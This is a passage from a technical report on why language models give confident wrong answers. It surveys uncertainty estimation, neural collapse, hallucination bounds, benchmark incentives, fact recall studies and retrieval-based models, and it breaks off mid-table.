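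Spectral normalization approximates this constraint with little computation. It sets the upper limit by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The lower limit comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If a layer computes $x + g(x)$, and $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c < 1$, the outputs are at least $1-c$ times as far apart as the inputs. This guarantee weakens with depth. With $c = 0.5$, ten layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

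Three methods built on this idea. DUQ (van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2020) gives each class a central point and treats distance from the nearest one as uncertainty. It enforces the constraint by penalizing how strongly the output responds to changes in the input. SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), combines spectral normalization with an output layer that becomes less certain far from the training data. DDU, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), keeps the ordinary output layer. After training, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features and flags images whose features are improbable under all of these distributions.

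Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last three columns give the AUROC for detecting images from other collections.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
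| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five networks averaged | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU uses one network but did about as well as five, and it lost no accuracy. DUQ did worse than the ordinary network. It can also be hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ at first failed to reach reasonable quality on larger data sets, and attributes this to the penalty.

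The comparison doesn't show how much of DDU's gain came from preserving distances, because DDU also used a different detector. A later paper, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), reports that adding the constraint raised one method's AUROC on house numbers from 0.498, roughly chance, to 0.959, and another's from 0.876 to 0.958. But the constrained and unconstrained versions also had different architectures, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

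In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Postels, Segu and colleagues found that the strength of some of these constraints was only weakly related to how well the methods detected unfamiliar images. They also found that the methods' uncertainty was a poor guide to accuracy as images became more distorted. Part of the difficulty is choosing which distance to preserve, because moving a picture of a cat a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values without making the cat less familiar.

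### Neural collapse

Late in training, a classifier's features often become more orderly. In neural collapse, the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that complete collapse requires training well beyond the point where the network makes no training errors, but that the trend appears earlier. A common measure is

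$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ describes the spread between class centres, and $\dagger$ marks a generalized inverse. A lower value means stronger collapse.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports that neural collapse can improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which suggests that compression does not always hide them. The researchers trained networks of five designs on 100 classes of everyday photographs from ImageNet and tested them on eight other collections, including birds, flowers and aircraft. Each network had an encoder, where a penalty for placing images too close together kept the features spread out, and a projector, where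 fixed weights and vectors of equal length encouraged collapse.

For a network called VGG17, the detection error was 87.6 percent using the encoder's features and 65.1 percent using the projector's more collapsed ones. The encoder's features did better at transfer, which the researchers measured by training a small classifier on the features to recognize the classes in the new collections. The error was 41.9 percent with the encoder's features and 66.4 percent with the projector's. Across the layers of VGG17, stronger collapse went with better detection (a correlation of 0.77 between NC1 and detection error) and worse transfer (−0.60 between NC1 and transfer error).

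Later layers differ from earlier ones in ways other than collapse, so comparing layers doesn't isolate the effect of collapse. The researchers also trained several versions of the network, which allows comparisons at the same stage. This table gives NC1 as measured in the projector, or just before the output in the ordinary network.

| Version of VGG17 | NC1 | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty on the encoder | 0.260 | 67.5% |
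| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Main design | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Projector with trainable weights | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| Vectors of unequal length | 0.579 | 68.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 94.9% |

The ordinary network had the weakest collapse and the worst detection, and holding the projector's weights fixed strengthened collapse and improved detection. But something besides collapse must also affect detection, because the most collapsed version wasn't the best detector, and the one-layer projector did badly despite collapsing slightly more than the main design. Even the best detector accepted nearly two thirds of unfamiliar images, including 99 percent of the aircraft.

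In a smaller experiment, extra collapse worsened the detection of unfamiliar images. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a penalty that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved, but the average AUROC for detection fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small, and Ray had trained the detector partly on house numbers, one of the three kinds of unfamiliar image in the test.

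Researchers disagree about what one earlier experiment showed. Haas and colleagues found that scaling all feature vectors to the same length improved detection of unfamiliar inputs. Harun and colleagues cite this as evidence that collapse helps detection, because the scaling makes collapse happen sooner. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that collapse harms detection and that the scaling partly offsets the harm.

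### Where the unfamiliar image lands

Neural collapse describes how tightly familiar images cluster, while feature collapse depends on where unfamiliar ones land. Suppose two classes have their centres at −1 and +1 on a line, and a detector accepts anything within two standard deviations of a centre. The detector accepts an unfamiliar image at 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.3, but not if training has reduced it to 0.1. It accepts an image that lands exactly on +1, as (1, 1000) does when the features keep only $x_1$, however tight the cluster is.

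Tighter clusters should therefore help detect an unfamiliar image when it differs in features the classifier uses, but do little when it differs only in features the classifier has discarded. Yang and colleagues provide the closest test of this. They took DINOv2, a network pretrained on very varied images, and fine-tuned it to classify a single type of image. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured how far each new image's features were from those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. The figures are average detection errors over ten data sets.

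| Network | Unseen classes, same type of image | Other types of image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Original screens first, then fine-tuned | 65.2% | 3.2% |

Learning to classify satellite photographs, for instance, made the network better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of land but worse at detecting pictures that weren't satellite photographs. Using both networks in turn kept most of each one's strengths. This also fits Harun and colleagues' results, because their 100 classes were varied enough that many of the features separating them would also distinguish new objects. However, Yang and colleagues didn't measure neural collapse, so the explanation is still partly conjecture.

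Neural collapse can hide a difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs without erasing it. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, observe that collapse concentrates most of the variation in the few directions that separate the classes, so an unusual value in another direction adds little to the total distance. They measured distance in the two sets of directions separately and rescaled each by its normal variation. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, this reduced the detection error on handwritten digits from 31.3 to 2.3 percent. But a standard score computed from the network's outputs already had an error of 0.01 percent on the same digits, so the failure came from the distance measure rather than the network. On a larger ImageNet model, the average error fell only from 57.1 to 54.6 percent.

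The best detector may therefore depend on how collapsed a network is. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores and found that their rankings tended to be similar across networks with similar patterns of collapse, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. In convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between classes worked best for images close to the training data, while scores based on the shape of the clusters became more competitive for distant ones. These results are correlational, and the researchers say that testing for a causal effect still requires training networks with controlled degrees of collapse.

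### From unfamiliar images to missing facts

Training discards information that the model's task doesn't require, and language models have a broader task than classifiers. A language model has to predict the names in its training text as well as the facts about them, so training is more likely to keep features that mark a name as familiar.

The comparison works less well when the model is missing a single fact about a person. A handwritten digit looks nothing like colon tissue, but a question about Ivo's language looks just like one about Ana's, and the training text mentions both people. A distance-preserving network would keep Ivo's features apart from Ana's whether or not the text had stated his language. A question about Nadia is closer to an unfamiliar image, because at least her name is new.

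Recognizing a familiar kind of image also takes little memory. DDU stores one average and one description of the spread for each class. These take up the same space whether there are 50,000 training images or 5 million. This works because new pictures of cats resemble old ones. True birthdays don't cluster apart from false ones, so a few averages can't replace the memory for each fact that Guo and Li's bound requires.

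## Is lack of memory the main cause of false confidence in large models?

Lack of memory can explain why a large model is missing a fact, but it probably isn't the main reason the leading models answer anyway. Models with similar knowledge differ greatly in how often they guess, and the same model can guess far more often in one language than in another. Other possible explanations for false confidence are that the training text never contained the fact, that tests reward guessing, or that the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it.

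### Facts the training text never gave

Kalai and Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that some errors don't come from a lack of memory. Even a model that remembers its whole training text will make things up if it reproduces the statistics of real text.

Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them (20 percent) are about people whose birthdays appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20 percent of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. The order of the statements is arbitrary, so any of them could have come last, and a birthday stated only once would have been new at that point.

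A model that only repeated its training statements would give all of its probability to statements that make up about 80 percent of new text. A model calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense has to give the other 20 percent to birthdays that weren't in its training data. Nothing in that data shows which dates are right for these people, so nearly all of these statements will be false. The theorem sets a minimum hallucination rate equal to the share of facts that appear once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and some small terms. A perfectly calibrated model would be wrong in about 20 percent of its birthday statements, while one miscalibrated by 5 percentage points could get down to about 15 percent.

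The model may recall the birthdays of all 2,000 people whose dates appeared once, so these errors need not involve them. That number is used only to estimate how many other facts are missing from the training text. The errors in Guo and Li's account, by contrast, arise even when a model has trained on every fact. More memory would reduce those errors, but it wouldn't supply a birthday that the training text never gave.

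The accounts are compatible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues consider a test in which a model judges whether answers are valid, with equal numbers of valid and invalid answers. They prove that the model's error rate when generating answers is at least roughly twice its error rate on this test. If a shortage of memory makes a model worse at judging answers, the minimum error rate for the answers it generates also rises.

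The 2024 theorem doesn't apply to a model that declines to answer, because such a model no longer imitates its training text. That leaves the question of why chat models don't decline more often.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess when unsure because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $k/(k+1)$. That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of one point and 90 percent for a penalty of nine.

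In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) recount Kalai and colleagues' view that ordinary benchmarks reinforce overconfidence in the training that follows pretraining. They designed their benchmark around this argument, deducting one point for each wrong answer. On this account, a model might have a good internal signal that it lacks a fact and guess anyway, because guessing has been rewarded. Models with similar knowledge could then differ widely in how often they guess.

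In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that checks models' responses about entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave responses that matched the entity's description in 38.8 percent of cases. But Llama hallucinated in 30 percent of cases and Gemma in 58.7 percent, because Llama abstained more often, in about 31 percent of cases compared with less than 3 percent for Gemma. Llama may have declined some questions it could have answered, so the two models' knowledge may not be exactly equal.

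*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* makes a cleaner comparison by testing models on the same facts in Arabic and English. All five models hedged more in Arabic. When Llama 3.1 didn't know a fact, it hedged 51.5 percent of the time in Arabic but only 5 percent of the time in English. A lack of memory is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between languages in the same model, especially since Llama knew slightly more of the facts in English.

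Both results suggest that something other than the amount of stored knowledge affects how often models guess. They don't show that benchmarks are responsible, because developers could have produced the same difference by including few examples of refusal in their English training data, without looking at any test scores.

### Facts a model has stored but can't retrieve

Models sometimes give wrong answers about facts they have learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and graded more than 4 million responses.

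To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or, in a second task, answer a question about it. It attempted each task eight times, and the fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct. A fact counted as known if the model passed the same test on each of four questions asked without the article. Two asked for the answer directly, such as where the band Oasis played its first concert, and two asked in reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

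GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Such models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without extended reasoning, and 11 to 12 percent even with it. Rare facts were harder mainly because the models had trouble recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 63 percent of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 85 percent of those from the most-viewed ones.

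The test for encoding is much easier to pass than the test for knowledge. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it succeeds at just one of two tasks, with plenty of context, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. The context also narrows the possible answers, so picking the right one takes less stored information. Some facts that look inaccessible may therefore be only partly stored.

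A lack of memory can't explain all of the recall failures, because reasoning recovered many of the facts without any outside information. Reasoning let models designed for it recover 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. The models might have inferred some answers from other facts, but Calderon and colleagues think this was uncommon because each question depended on a single fact.

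Results on reverse questions also suggest a problem with recall. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse. When the researchers offered a choice of answers, reverse questions were no harder than the originals for any of the 13 models. But choosing among a few options takes less information than producing an answer, as with the verification tests that Davidson and colleagues ran.

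A record of which facts a model has learned wouldn't prevent false confidence of this kind. It would correctly show that the model had learned where Oasis first played, but the model might still confidently name the wrong club. The study doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers asked for short answers and left refusals out of the scores, so the results are better evidence about why models are wrong than about why they are confident.

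### Facts that seem to be missing altogether

For more obscure facts, storage looks like the bigger problem. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,311 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, model size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

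Li's choice of questions probably strengthened this relationship. Li used six models of increasing size to set the tiers, and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate test of factual knowledge, was also closely related to size in the ten models for which Li had scores.

Two other results suggest that storage matters more than recall for these facts. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their accuracy correlated more closely with the total number of parameters than with the number in use ($R^2$ of 0.67 compared with 0.41). Newer models were also hardly better than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a test that relies heavily on reasoning, rose by about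 2 points a month. If recall were the main obstacle, nearly three years of improvements in training would probably have helped more.

The relationship with size doesn't prove that the models had run out of memory. Gu and colleagues found that larger models also learn facts that appear less often in the training data. A smaller model may therefore fail to learn a rare fact even if it has room to store it.

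*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* found even larger gaps. It tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's valid answers were right. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, every model had at least 58 percent unknown. Letting Gemma-4-12B reason before answering raised the share of facts it knew only from 6.5 to 9 percent in Arabic and from 10 to 11.7 percent in English.

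*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* concludes that the knowledge is missing, partly because 91 to 98 percent of the unknown facts never appeared in any of the eight answers. But a fact that a model could retrieve only in its original context would produce the same result. The study did not supply that context, so some of these facts might have passed Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding. The paper acknowledges that the practical effect is the same whether a fact is absent or impossible to extract.

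The choice of facts largely determines which explanation looks right. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia because developers are likely to prioritize it in training, and they kept only facts with a single clear answer. GPT-5 had encoded nearly all of those facts, but it correctly answered only 44 percent of the questions in Li's second-hardest tier. In the hardest tier, the leading models answered just 22 to 28 percent correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

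The answer also depends on which models are tested. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 percent of Calderon and colleagues' facts at 1 billion parameters and 23 percent at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 mostly had trouble recalling facts from the same test set, but a study of small models would have found a shortage of stored facts.

### A familiar name and an unknown year

Li's results also show that missing facts are most likely to lead to confident errors on questions about when something was founded or opened. These questions had wrong-answer rates of 37 to 47 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for questions about capitals. A model that doesn't refuse can answer them with any plausible year.

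An entity's fame improves models' accuracy less on these dates than on names. Li measured fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions covering the entity, and calculated how often models gave the right name or year.

| Wikipedia language editions | Name correct | Year correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Texts about a famous bridge nearly always give its name but seldom the year it opened. A model needs enough mentions of each fact to learn it, so it can become very familiar with the bridge without learning the date. This is the same gap as Ivo's missing language. The last row covers only 39 questions, so the apparent drop in accuracy on years may be due to chance.

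Models did worse on the founding years of towns than the towns' prominence would predict, and better than predicted on the founding years of academic journals. Li suggests that the kind of text explains the difference, because journals' names and dates recur in bibliographies, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of an article.

### Does memorization cause overconfidence?

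Another explanation blames overconfidence on memorization, which seems to reverse the report's thesis. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked four models to write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident they could solve. The researchers then altered each problem by replacing technical terms with equivalent ones, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15 percent. They asked the model to solve the altered problem or declare it infeasible.

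Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled 46 percent of the altered problems infeasible, Mistral Large 58 percent, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79 percent each. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models drew confidence from memorized problems and mistook it for a general ability to reason. The abstract of the ICML version of *Mirage of Mastery* calls the link between memorization and poor self-knowledge causal.

The experiment doesn't establish that link. The researchers inferred memorization from the changed judgments without looking for the original problems in the training data. The alterations may also have made some problems confusing, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand. The models judged the original and altered problems under different prompts, which alone could have changed their answers.

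Even if the interpretation is right, it doesn't contradict the thesis, because it concerns skills rather than facts. A model can infer little from a memorized solution about whether it can solve similar problems, but a trace of Ana's language helps it judge whether it has learned what her language is. Most of the changes were also towards caution. A model that has memorized one problem and declines an unfamiliar version is responding to the limits of what it has stored, though it may be too cautious if it could have solved the new version by reasoning.

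The study suggests that memory traces are useful only up to a point. A model that recognizes a problem can mistake familiarity for competence, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked about Andrej Karpathy's papers.

### Do knowledge and abstention improve together?

In current models, knowing more and guessing less seem to be largely separate. Jackson and colleagues' benchmark measures both with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

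In the original results from 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 percent, the joint highest, but a hallucination rate of 81 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16 percent and a hallucination rate of 26 percent. If lack of stored knowledge were the main cause of guessing, one would expect Claude 4.5 Haiku to have the higher hallucination rate.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of its benchmark without the questions that had become too easy. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude have the highest accuracies, led by Claude Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4 percent) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11 percent) have the lowest hallucination rates, followed by Command A+ (14 percent). Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. The figures marked "about" in this table are calculated from the published ones.

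| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Gemini 4 Argon's net score is not among the top three, which implies an accuracy below 50 percent. No model is in the top three for both accuracy and hallucination rate.

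Changes between successive models also suggest that hallucination rates depend not only on how much a model knows. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2 percent compared with 65.4 percent) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 percent compared with 63.6 percent), and the two changes cancelled out in the net score. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92 to 51 percent while accuracy rose only modestly.

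A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model can tell what it knows. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100 percent because it never declined a question it couldn't answer correctly. If it declined half of the questions at random, it would have 30 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 refusals. Its hallucination rate would fall to 29 percent, or 20 of the 70 questions it didn't answer correctly. This would require no self-knowledge, but its accuracy would halve.

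Random refusals can't explain GPT-6 Astra's improvement, because its accuracy went up. They can't explain Gemini 4 Carbon's results either. About 93 percent of its full answers were right, so if it had declined questions at random, it could have answered about 93 percent of all the questions correctly, far more than the record of 68 percent.

Accuracy can also fall because a model has become more cautious. In Li's tests, which gave no credit for refusing, accuracy dropped from 73.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.9 percent for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals rather than to lost knowledge.

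A model doesn't need much extra memory to abstain as well as Gemini 4 Carbon does. Even if the questions gave no hint of whether it knew the answer, a record of about 3 bits per known fact would let it accept every question it could answer and only 11 percent of the others. It may need less, because a question's topic and apparent difficulty provide clues, as Kazei found with Qwen.

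## Does storing facts outside the model make gaps visible?

In the table of ten people, a fact missing from the training text appears as a blank cell. A language model could look facts up in such a table if its weights held the rules and a separate database held the facts. The limit on what a model's own memory can reject would then no longer apply to those facts. Researchers have built several models like this. A lookup in their databases can show that a fact is missing, but the models mostly keep writing anyway.

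### A fast memory beside a slow one

The idea has a precedent in theories of the brain. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that people have two complementary learning systems, a hippocampus that quickly records individual episodes and a neocortex that slowly learns what they have in common. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues recount the original argument in *Latent learning* (2025), which was that the fast system can take in new information without disturbing the knowledge in the slow one. Replaying the episodes later lets the slow system absorb them gradually. A language model's weights resemble the slow system, which may be why teaching Zucchet and colleagues' model about new people damaged what it knew about the original ones.

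Lampinen and colleagues suggest that episodes also keep details that didn't matter at the time. Rats that explored a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water, but went straight to them later when they needed them. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can say whom Plato taught, but often can't say who taught Aristotle unless the sentence is in its prompt. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* makes the general point that abstractions learned for one task discard details that a very different task might need. Whether the text ever gave Ivo's language is one such detail, because ordinary training never tests a model on it.

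The researchers tested the idea with transformers trained from scratch. In one experiment, the training text fully defined many codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols with output symbols, but for some codebooks the worked examples never used certain symbols. The model could recite the definitions, and it could encode the unused symbols when the definition was in its prompt, but it nearly always failed without it. In another experiment, the model learned 20,000 relations and the reversals of all but 200 of them, and it nearly always failed on the 200 missing reversals. Adding the relevant training document to the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, largely solved both problems.

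Retrieval helped less in richer settings. With retrieval, agents in a maze got better at reaching objects they had passed but never had as a goal, though they still did much worse than on goals they had practised. On text about categories such as birds, models without retrieval already did fairly well when similar things shared properties, using the same kind of inference that leads a model to assume Kim speaks French.

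A model also has to learn how to use what it retrieves. When no training document stated a relation together with its reversal, the model got only about 12 percent of the 200 missing reversals right, even with the right document in the prompt. In the main experiments, the researchers always supplied at least one relevant document, so the results show what a perfect search could achieve. When they supplied only irrelevant documents, the model did little better on the held-out cases than it had without retrieval.

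### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program compares the user's question with a large collection of passages and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. A common search method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added four passages retrieved this way to the prompts of a model with 360 million parameters. Its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions rose from 1.3 to 15.3 percent.

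But the search returns its four highest-ranked passages even if no passage gives Ivo's language, just as a transformer's internal lookup always returns some blend of values. The four passages might be about other people called Ivo, and the model then has to detect that the answer is missing. This should be easier than detecting a gap in its own weights, because the passages are in its input and it needs no record of its training.

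Small models are poor at noticing when the passages they're given don't contain the answer. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, giving it five passages per question. Its F1 score was 86.1 when one of the passages contained the answer and 54.3 when none did. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the model scored 35.7 and abstained only 11 percent of the time. If abstentions earned no credit, wrong or incomplete answers account for the remaining 53 points out of 100. The model had trained on only 10 billion tokens, so a leading model might abstain much more reliably.

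Models also sometimes ignore the information they retrieve or invent details that it doesn't contain, according to *KARLA* (2026).

Irrelevant passages can make answers worse. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, asked a 1.9-billion-parameter model questions whose answers appeared in its training data. It got 22.6 percent right from memory, and 19.4 percent when the prompt included one passage that matched the question's words but didn't contain the answer. When the prompt contained the answer, adding four irrelevant passages between the answer and the question lowered accuracy from 49.2 to 37.8 percent. The researchers didn't measure confidence, so it is unclear whether the irrelevant passages raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers or only made it less accurate.

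### Learning to look facts up

A model used with RAG still has facts in its weights and can fall back on them. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. They now call the design a limited-memory language model.

First, a separate model inserts a lookup before each specific fact in the training text. Before Napoleon's date of birth, for example, it inserts a query with the entity "Napoleon" and the relation "Birth Date", followed by the answer. These facts also go into a database, which held 54.6 million entries built from Wikipedia. The new model then trains on the marked text with the usual loss, excluding the answers inside the lookups, so it learns to write the queries but isn't trained to memorize the answers. The date appears again in the sentence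 itself, where the model can copy it from the lookup. In use, the model writes a query, the database supplies the answer, and the model continues the text.

Feldman and colleagues' Co-LMLM works similarly but doesn't put the query into words. The model produces a marker, and the software uses the model's internal vector at that point to search for the closest stored fact. The larger of Co-LMLM's two databases has about 2.2 billion entries.

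The table compares the largest models of each kind, using their Wikipedia databases, with ordinary models trained on the same text. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Ordinary model | With database | Database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, biographies (FactScore) | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
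| Zhao, completing factual statements | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, questions about rare entities | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Co-LMLM, hard factual questions | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the databases. Zhao and colleagues' model could still complete 38.5 percent of the statements without its database, so the weights hold some facts or at least support good guesses.

Moving facts out of the weights did little harm to language ability, as far as these tests can show. On five tests of language understanding, Zhao and colleagues' model averaged 37.8 percent and the ordinary one 37.7. Random guessing would score 30.7, so there was little room for a loss to show. The Co-LMLM trained on more varied text provides better evidence, scoring 55.1 percent against 55.0 for its ordinary counterpart. A version trained only on Wikipedia did slightly worse than its ordinary counterpart,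 at 40.6 against 41.8.

### When the lookup finds nothing

The 2026 version of *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, by Zhao and colleagues, argues that asking for a fact outside the database causes a lookup failure that software can detect. This is an advantage over ordinary models. If the database lists no language for Ivo, the failed search directly shows the gap, no matter how familiar the model is with his name.

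Designs handle a failed lookup differently. In the 2025 version, the software inserts "unknown" when it finds no close match, and the model continues writing. Zhao and colleagues note that they hadn't trained the model to handle this. In the test with factual statements, the model instead continued as if it had never made the query. Co-LMLM also falls back on its weights when nothing matches, which lets it answer questions that its database doesn't cover. But with the database switched off, it got only 0.5 percent of the hard factual questions right, so most of these fallback answers are probably wrong. The user then sees a confident error, even though the software could have detected the gap. Developers could instead show the failed lookup to the user or train the model to abstain.

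An experiment on forgetting comes closest to testing what happens when facts are absent. Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries for 5 percent of the questions in a set covering 200 invented authors. The model's answers to those questions were then statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never trained on them. This shows that deletion works, but not that it makes the gap visible, because a model that has never learned a fact may still give a made-up answer.

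Lookups can also return the wrong fact instead of failing. Queries rarely match the stored entries word for word, so the software accepts the most similar entry if its similarity exceeds a threshold (0.6 in Zhao and colleagues' model). In a sample biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the model queried the database for the year he joined his club. The database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model wrote "2013", which can't have come from that lookup.

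As in any membership test, a stricter threshold would also reject some true facts, here those stored under different wording. Zhao and colleagues also tried allowing only queries that exactly match database entries. Such a query always finds something, so the model can't discover that Ivo's language is missing and has to ask about something else. This version also made more mistakes, with a FactScore of 23.5 compared with 31.9.

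Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers about rare entities and found 45 errors. In 32 of them, the model searched for the answer but the database returned something else. For example, when asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, it retrieved a cinematographer and a photography magazine. In 12 cases, the model never looked up the fact, and in one it retrieved the right answer but didn't use it. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a search failed because of the retriever or because the fact was missing from the database.

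Making the model search before every answer helped somewhat. Across all 1,399 questions about rare entities, searching corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong.

### Training without names

Cohen and colleagues kept facts out of the weights in a different way. Their knowledgeless models train on text in which a program has replaced names with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but usually gets a different one in the next, so the model can follow a story without learning anything lasting about the people in it. The program leaves dates and numbers unchanged. When someone asks a question, the software replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages, then restores them in the answer.

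A model that sees only placeholders can't treat a familiar name as a sign that it knows the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Andrej Karpathy. Ana, Ivo and Nadia are all equally unfamiliar to it. But the program also replaces the names of cities and languages, so the model can't learn some useful rules, such as that people in Paris usually speak French.

After training on 20 billion tokens, a knowledgeless model completed 3.7 percent of factual statements from memory, while an ordinary model trained on the same text completed 33.8 percent. When the prompt contained the relevant information, the knowledgeless model completed 45.6 percent and the ordinary model 38.9 percent. In a separate comparison on general language tests, the knowledgeless model averaged 65.8 and the ordinary model 64.4, although the knowledgeless model scored 2.4 points lower on telling apart the senses of a word.

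The knowledgeless models also abstained more. The abstention rates in this table come from a test in which every prompt included five retrieved passages. The rates of unsupported answers come from another test, in which the model chose whether to search.

| Test | Abstained: ordinary | Abstained: knowledgeless | Unsupported: ordinary | Unsupported: knowledgeless |
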